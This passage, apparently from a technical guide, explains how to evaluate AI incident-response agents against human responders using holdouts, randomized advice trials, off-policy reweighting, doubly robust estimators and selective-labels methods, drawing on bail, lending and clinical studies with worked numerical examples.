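For each incident, the log should record the severity level, the holdout probability, the result of the draw, the eventual responder and the reason for any override. If the company later changes the holdout rates, it can't reliably reconstruct the probability that applied to an earlier incident. When rates differ between incidents, the evaluator needs these probabilities to weight the incidents back to their original mix.

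### How many incidents a holdout needs

In the worked example, humans choose the right mitigation in 79.5% of incidents and the agent in 84.5%. Suppose the company lets the agent handle all 1,000 incidents a month except for a 5% holdout. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With h and p for the accuracy of humans and the agent, and r for the number of agent-handled incidents per human-handled one, the required number of human-handled incidents is

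n = 7.85 × [h(1 − h) + p(1 − p)/r] / (p − h)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. A 5% holdout has r = 19, so

n = 7.85 × (0.163 + 0.131/19) / 0.05² ≈ 530

At 50 incidents a month, this takes nearly 11 months. If the true difference were 2.5 points, it would take about three and a half years.

The calculation assumes that someone labels all 950 of the agent's incidents each month. If experts label only 50 of them, the wait rises to more than 18 months. If they label 200, it is about 12 months, so labeling four agent-handled incidents for every human-handled one gives most of the benefit of labeling them all. Time to mitigation needs no expert labels, but it varies so much that the sample may have to be larger.

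Doubling the holdout to 10% cuts the wait to less than six months and barely changes how many additional wrong mitigations the holdout causes in total. Humans are right 5 percentage points less often in this example, so a 5% holdout leads to about 2.5 additional wrong mitigations a month and a 10% holdout to about 5. By the time each holdout has run long enough to detect the difference, the totals are 27 and 28. A company that needs a decision should therefore prefer a larger, shorter holdout, and can keep a small one running afterward to notice changes. It should fix the length in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated looks, because checking an ordinary test every month and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms.

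The average can also hide that the agent does worse than humans on one kind of incident. The agent is right on 95% of the 700 routine incidents and 60% of the 300 novel ones. If humans are right on 79.5% of both kinds, the agent is 15.5 points better on routine incidents and 19.5 points worse on novel ones.

| Holdout | Human-handled per month | Months to detect the average difference | Months for routine incidents | Months for novel incidents |
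|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all | 50 | 10.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 10% of all | 100 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3% of routine, 10% of novel | 51 | 13.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The agent and the human responders differ more within each kind of incident than they do on average, so the differences within each kind can be detected much sooner. Holding out more of the novel incidents makes the difference on those incidents quicker to measure, but the average difference takes longer because most incidents are routine. The company has to decide which difference it wants to measure before it sets the holdout rates.

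The company should also run the agent in shadow mode on held-out incidents, so that experts can grade the agent and the human on the same incident. If the two usually fail on the same incidents, far fewer incidents are needed for the comparison. In the extreme case where humans also failed on every incident the agent failed on, about 150 held-out incidents would be enough, which would take three months to collect if 5% of incidents were held out.

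A holdout includes only incidents the agent is allowed to handle. If a company has 1,000 incidents a month and allows the agent to take only 590, a 5% holdout contains about 30, and the company learns nothing from it about how the agent would have handled the other 410.

### A trial with judges and a risk score

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) compared decisions by a human alone, a human with AI and AI alone, using a trial that randomized only the AI's advice. The trial was in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A scoring system, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, and these scores lead to a recommendation. In each case, the judge had a random 50% chance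 of seeing the recommendation. The published analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases from interim data.

Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision by what the person would do if released on a signature. The judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime or by requiring bail from someone who wouldn't have committed one. Selective labels hide the second kind of error, so the judge's total error rate is unknown both with and without the score, but the difference between those two rates can be estimated.

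Invented numbers show why.

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, no new crime | 500 | 520 |
| Signature, new crime | 160 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 340 | 330 |

Because chance formed the groups, both contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released on a signature. If that number is 700, the judge imposed needless bail on 200 people without the score and 180 with it. If it is 800, the figures are 300 and 280. The score prevents 20 needless bail decisions either way. In general,

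change in error rate = change in (signature, new crime) − ℓ × change in (signature, no new crime)

where ℓ is the weight of a needless bail decision relative to a wrong release. Everything on the right except ℓ is in the records, and ℓ is a value judgment. In this example the score prevents 10 wrong releases and 20 needless bail decisions, so the judge makes 30 fewer errors per 1,000 cases if both count equally.

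The trial can give only a range for the difference in error rates between the score alone and the judge, because the score didn't make the decisions in any group. When the score recommends bail and the judge releases the person, the outcome shows which was right. When the score recommends release and the judge requires bail, we don't observe what the person would have done if released without bail. Suppose this second kind of disagreement happens in 100 of 1,000 cases. If all 100 people would have committed crimes, the score alone would make 100 more errors than the judge in those cases. If none would have, it would make 100 fewer. The range for the difference in error rates is therefore 20 percentage points wide. Combining the two randomized groups can narrow it, since outcomes observed in one group limit what is possible in the other.

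In the real data, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the rate of needless bail or wrong releases. The score alone would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge did, while the difference in wrong releases was generally not significant. The judge was clearly preferable to the score if a needless bail decision counted at least 1.78 times as much as a wrong release. The score was not clearly preferable at any weight between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also too harsh.

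These results are weak evidence about current incident agents because they come from interim data from one county and concern a simple scoring formula and an old language model. The method is more useful, since it fits alerts that may clear by themselves, where an engineer decides whether to act or wait. Once the engineer acts, nobody learns whether waiting would have been enough. A company could randomize the agent's advice and measure how much it changes the number of needless mitigations, without knowing the total.

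Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that advice affects the outcome only by changing the decision, which would often be false in an outage. Advice may lead an engineer to make the same rollback 20 minutes sooner, which changes the harm to users but not the decision. An evaluator would have to treat an early rollback and a late one as different decisions. In courts, the law may require a human to decide, but a company that already lets its agent act alone can withhold the agent's action at random and directly measure outcomes with and without it.

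### Random acceptance in lending and fraud detection

Lenders don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the usual way.

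The random loans made it possible to measure the error from evaluating a scoring model only on normally approved applicants. The model's AUROC was typically off by 0.12. Reweighting those applicants to resemble the whole population did not help, and the typical error was 0.13. The random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than Monedo would have had from the same number of approvals at its usual rate of bad loans.

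Payment companies face the same choice when a model blocks transactions it considers fraudulent. In a talk published by InfoQ, a speaker from Stripe described a model that blocks charges scoring above 50 and asked what would happen if the company raised the limit to 70. Stripe can't answer this from the blocked charges because it never sees whether they were fraudulent. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat recommends adding randomness to the live system to evaluate the current model correctly and collect unbiased data for training the next one.

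The random share can vary by case. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, a 2021 research agenda, treats a uniform control group as the simplest option, but also describes letting more transactions through where the expected loss is low or the model is unsure. For insurance claims, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes investigating the most suspicious claims often but not always, and the least suspicious ones rarely but with some positive probability. An incident team could likewise leave more incidents to human responders where a slow response would do little damage, as long as every kind of incident it wants to measure has some chance of being left to them.

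### Weighing the cost of a holdout against its benefits

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate the best holdout size for medical risk scores. Doctors treat patients with high scores, which lowers those patients' risk, so a new score trained on the results would underestimate the danger. Training it on patients whose doctors saw no score avoids this. The total cost for N patients, n of them held out, is

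cost(n) = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a held-out patient and k₂(n) the average for everyone else, which falls as the score learns from more held-out patients. A larger holdout harms more people directly and helps the rest.

They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, using published figures and synthetic data. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout size was 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313 at almost the same total cost, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise erring on the large side, because total cost can rise faster when the holdout is too small.

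The 2.6% figure doesn't apply to incident response. Under their assumptions, the best holdout size grows roughly with the square root of the population, so a small organization needs a larger share. Their holdout also provides data for training a better score, while an evaluation holdout is worthwhile only if it changes who handles which incidents. In the worked example, the benefit could come quickly. Three months of a 5% holdout would cause seven or eight extra wrong mitigations and would probably show that humans do better on novel incidents. Sending those incidents back to humans would then avoid about 58 wrong mitigations a month. If the agent were better on every kind of incident, the holdout would cause more wrong mitigations and affect only the company's confidence in the agent.

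### Objections to holdouts

**Some users get a worse response.** If the agent is better, people who depend on a held-out service wait longer for the sake of others. They haven't agreed to this, and asking for volunteers would make the sample non-random. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) argues that every option can harm someone, since without a holdout an inaccurate model may harm the whole population. That argument is strongest before anyone knows whether the agent is better. It weakens as evidence accumulates, so a company should set a date for reviewing the holdout and a result that would end it. As in a shadow test, the company can also set a time limit after which the agent steps in. The incident stays in the human group for analysis, and the evaluator reports the result as "human first, then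 agent".

**Severe incidents are too rare.** If 10 of the 1,000 monthly incidents are severe, a 5% holdout contains one every two months. Raising the rate would add risk in the incidents where users can be harmed most, and even holding out half would supply only 60 a year, too few to settle how the agent compares with humans on them. Simulations and expert review are better sources of evidence, and a good result on minor incidents shouldn't count as evidence about severe ones.

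**Incidents affect each other.** A slow human response in one service may cause failures in others that the agent is handling, which makes the agent look worse. Assigning linked services to the same group, human or agent, reduces this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests in their trial to make it more credible that cases didn't influence each other.

The effect of engineers' workload is harder to separate out. With a 5% holdout, engineers respond to 50 incidents a month instead of 1,000, so they have more time for each one but may be out of practice. The comparison shows who should handle the next incident in a company that already relies on the agent, but not how well humans would do if the company removed it. Measuring that would require giving whole teams all their incidents back for weeks at a time.

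**Responders may try harder than usual when they know they are being measured.** An engineer who gets a routine page that the agent would normally take can guess why. In the worked example, humans still handle 410 incidents a month, so the company can send held-out incidents through the same queue without marking them. It must still tell responders whether the agent is making changes to the system, because an engineer and an agent who unknowingly work on the same outage could make it worse. If nearly every human page is a holdout, responders will recognize the holdouts even when they are unmarked. A long holdout helps in that case because extra effort tends to fade, and the evaluator can check whether human results decline after the first weeks.

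### When a holdout is indefensible

Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout defensible for a model used in Scotland to estimate a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. A family doctor who doesn't see the score can still examine and treat the patient, and any harm is likely to be small and slow. They consider a holdout unacceptable for the Epic sepsis model, even with consent, because sepsis can kill within hours and the patients are already in hospital. The objection to a holdout for sepsis depends on the warnings being useful. The emergency departments that measured a median lead time of zero had reason to doubt that they were, and where the benefit is in doubt, an ordinary clinical trial with safety monitoring may be justified.

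A company shouldn't randomly assign human responders to spreading attacks, or to failures in systems such as emergency calls or hospital equipment, if it has good reason to think the agent would stop them sooner. In the terms of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, k₁ is then effectively infinite, and the company has to accept a less accurate evaluation.

Some holdouts are hard to justify even when the incidents look harmless. If the holdout is too small to detect any difference that would matter, users bear the risk and the company learns nothing. The same is true if managers have already decided to keep the agent whatever the result. And if no qualified engineer is available to answer the page, the held-out users get neither a competent human nor the agent, so their outcomes wouldn't usefully measure Y(human alone).

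## Reweighting logged incidents with off-policy evaluation

A company that can't justify a holdout can still use its logs. The logs over-represent some incidents and actions, but an evaluator who knows by how much can correct for this by weighting each logged incident. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, which means using data produced by one decision rule, or policy, to estimate how another would perform. It has two uses for incident agents.

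| | Correcting the gold set | Estimating outcomes from human actions |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often is the agent right across all incidents? | What would have happened if the agent had acted? |
| Data | Expert labels on incidents left to humans | Engineers' actions and their outcomes |
| Propensity needed | The chance that the incident went to a human | The chance that the engineer chose that action |

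The router is often software, so the company can log exactly how likely it was to send each incident to a human. The evaluator has to estimate how likely an engineer was to choose a restart, because that probability can't be logged. Correcting the gold set is therefore usually the more reliable use of reweighting.

### Correcting the gold set

In the worked example, humans handle 140 of the 700 routine incidents and 270 of the 300 novel ones. The agent is right on 72.0% of these 410 incidents, but on 84.5% of all 1,000. Weighting the two categories by their original shares recovered the 84.5% figure. Inverse-probability weighting applies the same correction to each incident individually, so it also works when the router uses many features or a continuous risk score.

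Let N be the number of incidents of every kind, and let xᵢ be the recorded features of incident i. Hᵢ is 1 if a human handled the incident, which means that experts labeled it, and 0 if not. cᵢ is 1 if the agent's proposal was correct and 0 if not. The estimate is

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ Hᵢ × cᵢ / e(human | xᵢ)

where e(human | xᵢ) is the propensity for human handling. If one incident in five with those features has a label, each labeled one stands for five. In symbols, as long as routing and correctness are unrelated once x is known,

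E[H × c / e(human | x) | x] = e(human | x) × E[c | x] / e(human | x) = E[c | x]

Averaging this over all incidents gives the agent's overall accuracy. In the example, the propensity is 140/700 = 0.2 for routine incidents and 270/300 = 0.9 for novel ones, so the weights are 5 and 1.11. The agent is right on 133 of the labeled routine incidents and 162 of the novel ones:

(133 × 5 + 162 × 1.11) / 1,000 = (665 + 180) / 1,000 = 84.5%

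Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few labels now count for a lot. With wᵢ for the weight of labeled incident i, the effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (140 × 5² + 270 × 1.11²) ≈ 261

The 410 weighted labels are worth about as much as 261 unweighted ones, which raises the margin of error from 3.5 points to 4.4.

The basic formula has a further weakness if the router draws at random. Suppose chance leaves 150 routine incidents with humans one month instead of 140, and the agent is still right on 95% of them. The formula then gives 89.3%, only because more incidents than expected received a weight of 5. The self-normalized estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

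accuracy = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ / Σ wᵢ

It gives 85.0% for the same month. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

### Estimating outcomes from human actions

In the shadow-mode example, the agent and the responders chose different mitigations in 296 incidents a month, and nobody knows what the agent's choices would have led to. Off-policy evaluation estimates those outcomes from similar incidents in which an engineer took the action the agent would have chosen.

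Let aᵢ be the engineer's action in incident i, Yᵢ its outcome, and π(xᵢ) the action the agent would have taken. Mᵢ is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) write the estimate in this form:

average outcome = (1/N) × Σ Mᵢ × Yᵢ / e(aᵢ | xᵢ)

For incidents with features x, the engineer takes the agent's action with probability e(π(x) | x), and the log then records Y(π(x)). Dividing these outcomes by e(π(x) | x) cancels the probability, as before, and leaves the average of Y(π(x)).

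Suppose a log contains 100 crash alerts and 100 latency alerts. The agent would restart the program after every crash and drain traffic after every latency alert. Engineers restarted it in 80 of the crashes, and 72 of those services recovered within 30 minutes. They drained traffic in only 20 of the latency alerts, and 10 services recovered. The simple recovery rate among the 100 matching incidents is 82%. But four-fifths of those incidents are crashes, which are easier to fix, and the agent would face equal numbers of both. The weighted estimate is

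(72/0.8 + 10/0.2) / 200 = (90 + 50) / 200 = 70%

This is correct only if engineers had no unrecorded reason for choosing one action over the other. Dudík and colleagues argue that people usually understand a past policy better than they can predict outcomes. That is reasonable in advertising, one of their examples, because software can choose the ad and log the probability of choosing it. But an engineer may drain traffic because of something a colleague noticed on a graph, and then the 20 drained incidents differ from the other 80 in a way the log doesn't show.

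### Adding a prediction model

An evaluator could also train a model to predict outcomes and average its predictions, with no weights at all. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. It is precise but has a large bias if the model is wrong. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses weighted data only to correct their errors. For the gold set, with m(xᵢ) as the predicted chance that the agent is right, it is

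accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [m(xᵢ) + Hᵢ × (cᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / e(human | xᵢ)]

For outcomes, m(x, a) is the predicted result of action a, and the estimate is

average outcome = (1/N) × Σ [m(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + Mᵢ × (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / e(aᵢ | xᵢ)]

The estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. Usually both are somewhat wrong, and Dudík and colleagues also show that the bias is then the average product of the two errors, where the error in a propensity is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one.

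For routine incidents, the agent's true accuracy is 95% and the true propensity is 0.2. Suppose the model predicts 90% accuracy and the evaluator assumes a propensity of 0.25. The direct method gives 90%, which is 5 points too low. Basic weighting gives 95% × 0.2/0.25 = 76%, which is 19 points too low. The doubly robust estimate is 94%, which is 1 point too low, because its error is the product of the model's error (0.05) and the relative error in the weights (0.2).

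The correction also reduces random variation. If the router in the worked example draws at random with the stated propensities, the margin of error is about 10.4 points for basic weighting, 3.4 for the self-normalized estimator and 3.2 for the doubly robust one. The last two are below the 4.4 points implied by the effective sample size, because that calculation leaves out how rarely the agent fails on the heavily weighted routine incidents.

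Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets where they knew every answer but revealed the result of only one random guess per example. Weighting and the doubly robust method were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method had a much larger bias. The propensities in that test were exactly right, which isn't possible with real logs of human decisions.

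The evaluator should fit both models on incidents other than the ones being scored. To use all the data while doing this, Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, split the log into parts, score each part with a model fitted on the others, and average the results.

### When the agent keeps the incidents it is sure of

All of these estimators fail if the router uses information that x leaves out, as when the agent escalates the incidents it doubts. Apply that earlier variant to routine incidents only, with escalation whenever the agent's confidence is below a fixed threshold. The agent is right on 112 of the 140 it passes to humans and 553 of the 560 it keeps, but an evaluator who knows only that they are routine still uses a weight of 5:

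(112 × 5 + 180) / 1,000 = 74.0%

A doubly robust estimator doesn't help here. Its prediction model, trained on the human record, predicts that the agent is right on 80% of routine incidents. The labels match that prediction, so the estimate is again 74.0%, while the true figure is still 84.5%.

In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023), Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas estimate how well classifiers that decline to answer when unsure would do if they had to answer everything. They show that on fresh test data, the decision to abstain is unrelated to the classifier's score once the evaluator accounts for the whole input, because the classifier can't see the right answer when it decides. The same reasoning helps with an incident agent, but describing an incident as "routine" leaves out much of what the agent read. The log should therefore include the agent's confidence at the time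 of routing or, better, the probability that the router used.

Even with the confidence recorded, reweighting cannot represent the routine incidents above the threshold, because they had no chance of reaching a human and their propensity is therefore 0. Choe and colleagues prove that when a classifier abstains by a fixed rule, nobody can recover its full score from the visible answers, because it could be arbitrarily bad on the rest. Here the agent could be wrong on any number of the 560 incidents it kept without changing the human labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* likewise gets an exact answer only when recorded features explain the selection and every case had some chance of a label, and otherwise gets only a range.

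A little randomness at routing time restores overlap. Suppose the router sends 5% of the confident routine incidents to humans anyway, which is 28 a month. Each gets a weight of 20, the doubtful ones get a weight of 1, and the novel ones keep 1.11. On average, the estimate is

(27.65 × 20 + 112 + 180) / 1,000 = 84.5%

The router must log the 5% probability for each of these incidents, because an evaluator who saw only "routine" in the log would still use the wrong weights. The effective sample size is now about 86 out of 438 labels, and one more mistake among the 28 incidents would lower the score by 2 points. Routing a larger share at random would make the estimate steadier.

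If the threshold has been fixed all along, the company can still learn from incidents close to it. Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below such a threshold. If the agent escalates below 75% confidence, incidents at 74% and 76% should be nearly alike, so a jump in success rates between them measures the effect of handing the incident to a human. This estimate applies only at the threshold, so it is of little use for incidents on which the agent is 99% sure.

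### Actions that engineers never take

Estimates from human actions fail in the same way when the agent would do something that no engineer did. If engineers had never drained traffic after a latency alert in the 200-alert example, the true recovery rate under the agent would still be 70%, but basic weighting would give (72/0.8)/200 = 45%, because it counts all the latency alerts as failures. The self-normalized estimator would give 90%, because it ignores them.

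*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that this bias equals the expected reward from the actions nobody took, which the estimator counts as zero. More data doesn't reduce the bias. Capping large weights, a common remedy for unstable estimates, doesn't reduce it either, because the missing actions have no weights to cap.

The direction of the error depends on the outcome's scale. If the outcome is minutes of downtime, actions missing from the log count as zero minutes and look perfect. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, where a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad policy's choices are actions missing from the log, a company that chooses by weighted score may pick the bad policy, even with unlimited data.

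The evaluator should check that the weights average close to 1 over the whole log, counting incidents where the actions don't match as 0. In the example they average 0.5, because half of the agent's choices have no counterpart in the log. The evaluator should report that share before normalizing the weights, since normalizing hides it.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for actions missing from the log: forbidding the agent to take them, predicting their outcomes, and considering only policies that seldom choose them. They found the third particularly effective for training new policies. For incidents, forbidding untried actions is the most cautious choice, but it rules out new mitigations that might work better than the engineers' own. A company can learn about those by testing them in simulation or letting the agent try them on low-risk incidents.

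### Weights multiply across steps

So far, each incident has involved a single decision. A real trajectory contains many, such as which log to read, which hypothesis to test and which change to make. For a trajectory of T steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = [π(a₁ | h₁) / e(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(a_T | h_T) / e(a_T | h_T)]

Here hₜ is everything the responder had seen by step t, e(aₜ | hₜ) is the chance that an engineer would take action aₜ after seeing hₜ, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the chance that the agent would.

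Suppose there are two actions at every step and engineers choose each half the time. If an agent chooses one of them 60% of the time, its ratio is 1.2 when the engineer chose that action and 0.8 otherwise. The average squared ratio is 1.04, so the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1.04 per step. If the agent chooses the action 80% of the time, the factor is 1.36. Starting from 410 trajectories, the effective sample sizes are as follows:

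| Steps | Agent prefers one action 60% of the time | Agent prefers one action 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394 | 301 |
| 5 | 337 | 88 |
| 10 | 277 | 19 |
| 20 | 187 | Under 1 |
| 50 | 58 | Under 1 |

Twenty steps is not long for an investigation, as the number of read commands in SREGym showed.

Jiang and Li extend the doubly robust estimator to sequences by applying the correction at each step. It was usually more accurate than weighting alone in their tests, which included a simulated car with three actions and a 100-step limit. But they also prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator that makes no assumptions about how the system behaves. The bound contains the squared products of the ratios, so even a perfect prediction model can't remove the variance they cause. Weighting each step's reward only by the ratios up to that step helps when rewards arrive throughout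 the sequence, but it helps less in an incident, where the main reward comes at the end.

### Language-model agents

With a language-model agent, the ratios are much more extreme than in the table, because the agent writes its actions as free text. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that trajectory ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four benchmarks of tasks such as web shopping and question answering. They then used each estimator to rank versions of an agent and measured the correlation with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

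| Estimator | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Basic weighting | −0.61 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Self-normalized weighting | +0.48 |
| Learned simulator | +0.82 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the positive results for self-normalized weighting largely to rounding errors. Their own method, the learned simulator, is trained on logged trajectories to predict how the environment would respond to a new agent. Its lead is promising, but most of the versions it ranked were copies of a few agents that took random actions 0% to 100% of the time. Those should be easier to rank than two competent agents. Ranking agents correctly also doesn't establish that the simulator's absolute scores are right, so a company can't yet use it to determine whether an agent has reached 95%.

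Reweighting can also fail for single responses. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, had five language-model configurations answer 4,961 prompts and tried to rank them by reweighting the answers from one of them. For the configurations that differed from the logged one, the effective sample size was under 1% of the data. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the smoothed estimates ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The logged configuration had rarely written the kind of answer the others typically gave, and smoothing couldn't add those answers, so a high effective sample size doesn't prove overlap.

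Propensities are hard to obtain even for a language model. Landesberg and Narayan included a copy of the logged model with the same instructions. Its weights should all have been close to 1, which would have given an effective sample size of nearly 100%, but the effective sample size was 26%.

Some evaluators skip the weights and assume that the rest of a logged trajectory would have stayed the same if a different model had taken over partway. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this assumption by restarting coding agents from the middle of recorded runs. When a different model took over early, it chose a different next action in about three-quarters of the runs, and only 3% to 8% of the later recorded steps still applied. Predictions from the logs matched the real outcome at least 96% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They were wrong in all five cases where either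 the prediction or the real run was a success. The evidence about outcomes is weak because it rests on those five cases, from small models that solved at most 3% of the tasks. The evidence that trajectories diverge comes from about 900 runs and is much stronger.

Landesberg and Narayan got much better results by generating new answers from each configuration and scoring them with an automated judge calibrated on a small set of trusted labels. This ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly, and adding reweighted logs in a doubly robust estimator gave 94.1%. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the test doesn't show how well the method matches human experts. An incident evaluator can do the same by rerunning the agent on stored telemetry and comparing its new proposals with expert labels. The weights then only have to correct for which incidents have labels, and no longer depend on the probability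 of the agent's exact wording.

To estimate outcomes, the evaluator can reduce each incident to one choice from a short list, such as Google's standard mitigations. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, similarly reduced a health-coaching agent's decisions to which tool it used and whether it answered briefly or in detail, and made no claims beyond a single turn. Always using a tool had the best combined score, although it scored worst of four policies on the unweighted objective measure and nearly worst on user satisfaction. The combined score weighted the outcomes differently for different users, and the ranking depended heavily on that weighting. Always using a tool also appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, which the average did not show. The study had only seven users in four groups,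 so this finding is little more than a reason to check subgroups.

### Checks before trusting an estimate

An evaluator should start by comparing the estimated propensities with how often each action was taken. Of the incidents with an estimated 20% chance of reaching a human, about 20% should have reached one. In Ozolcer and Bae's data, the estimated probabilities were off by an average of about 16 percentage points for the choice of tool and 5 for the style of answer, so conclusions about tools deserve more caution than conclusions about style. The off-policy estimate should also change little when the evaluator caps the largest weights at, say, 10, 20 or 50. If it changes a lot, a handful of incidents probably determine the result.

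These checks can all pass even if the router used information that nobody recorded. The table compares two versions of the worked example. In the first, incidents are routed at random within each category. In the second, the agent keeps the routine incidents it is sure of. The comparison assumes that the agent's confidence matches its accuracy.

| Check | Random routing | Agent keeps what it is sure of |
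|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights (should be 1,000) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Effective sample size | 261 | 261 |
| Weighted share of routine incidents (should be 70%) | 70% | 70% |
| Weighted average confidence (should be 84.5%) | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| Estimated accuracy (truth: 84.5%) | 84.5% | 74.0% |

The error shows up only in the agent's confidence. The company knows the average confidence for all 1,000 incidents, so it can check whether the weighted gold set has the same average. It can also check anything else it records for every incident but doesn't use in the weights, such as the time of day, the number of affected services or the length of the agent's investigation. A mismatch means the weights don't account for some difference between the gold set and the full set of incidents, but a match is reassuring only if the quantity is related to how hard the incident was.

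The most direct check is to have experts label some of the incidents that the weights are supposed to represent. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new configuration to test whether a calibration still holds, and the same idea works here if experts label a random sample drawn with known probabilities. Khosravi and Huo explain in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) that known probabilities keep a doubly robust estimate correct on average, no matter how poor the prediction model is. In the version where the agent keeps the incidents it is sure of, the estimate from the weighted gold set is that the agent is right on about 80 of every 100 routine incidents it handled alone, but experts who labeled 100 of them at random would find it right on about 99.

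## Comparing without randomization: differences between responders, and bounds

Reweighting fails when people or software routed incidents for unrecorded reasons. An evaluator can still compare responders who face similar incidents but decide differently, or calculate the full range of scores possible given the missing labels. Neither approach needs a holdout. Much of the research on them concerns bail.

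Court records show whether a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem and proposed a way to compare human and algorithmic decisions without guessing the missing outcomes.

An engineer who receives an alert faces a similar choice. Closing the alert is like releasing a defendant, because if there was a real fault, trouble follows and appears in the log. Acting on the alert is like detaining the defendant. If the engineer restarts the program and the alert clears, nobody learns whether it would have cleared anyway. The parallel holds only for faults that soon become visible, since an analyst who closes an alert from a real attack may never find out that the attack happened.

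As in the Dane County bail trial, outcomes are missing for only one of the two decisions, in this case acting on an alert. The log therefore shows whether the agent would have been right to act on an alert the engineer closed, but not whether it would have been right to close one the engineer acted on.

### Contraction, step by step

Lakkaraju and colleagues call their method contraction because it shrinks the set of cases that a lenient decision-maker let through. For example, if two engineers each receive 100 similar alerts, the lenient one might close 90 and the stricter one 80.

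1. Start with the 90 alerts that the lenient engineer closed. Their outcomes are all known, and 9 turned bad.
2. Have the agent rank these 90 by risk, using only what the log contained when each alert arrived.
3. Remove the 10 riskiest, as if the engineer had acted on them. Of these 10, 5 had turned bad.
4. Compare the remaining 80, of which 4 turned bad, with the 80 that the stricter engineer closed, of which 6 turned bad.

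Both sides now have 80 closed alerts out of 100, so neither looks better just because it acts more often. The agent chose the extra ten alerts better than the stricter engineer did, but with so few alerts, the difference between 4 and 6 could easily be chance. The sample-size formula for holdouts gives about 1,900 alerts per engineer for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The result describes the lenient engineer and the agent together, because the ranking leaves out the ten alerts that the engineer acted on. An agent working alone might close some of them. Suppose it would also close 80 alerts, including three of those ten, and would still miss the same 4 problems. Nobody knows how the three would have turned out, so the agent alone would miss between 4 and 7 problems, a range that includes the stricter engineer's 6. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make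 the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows that the uncertainty about an AI acting alone depends on this group of cases, which the AI would let through but the human did not.

Contraction requires three assumptions. Alerts have to be assigned to engineers close to randomly, because a stricter engineer who covers a fragile service will see more real trouble for that reason alone. The lenient engineer has to close at least as many alerts as the policy being tested, so contraction can't evaluate an agent that would close 95 of the 100. The engineers also have to be about equally good at using information that the agent lacks. Otherwise the agent may get credit for the lenient engineer's work in dealing with the worst alerts before the agent ranked the rest.

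### The bail study in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and set aside about 203,000 for a final test. Under New York law, judges should consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a date. The researchers trained a program on some of the released defendants to predict the risk of a missed court date from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

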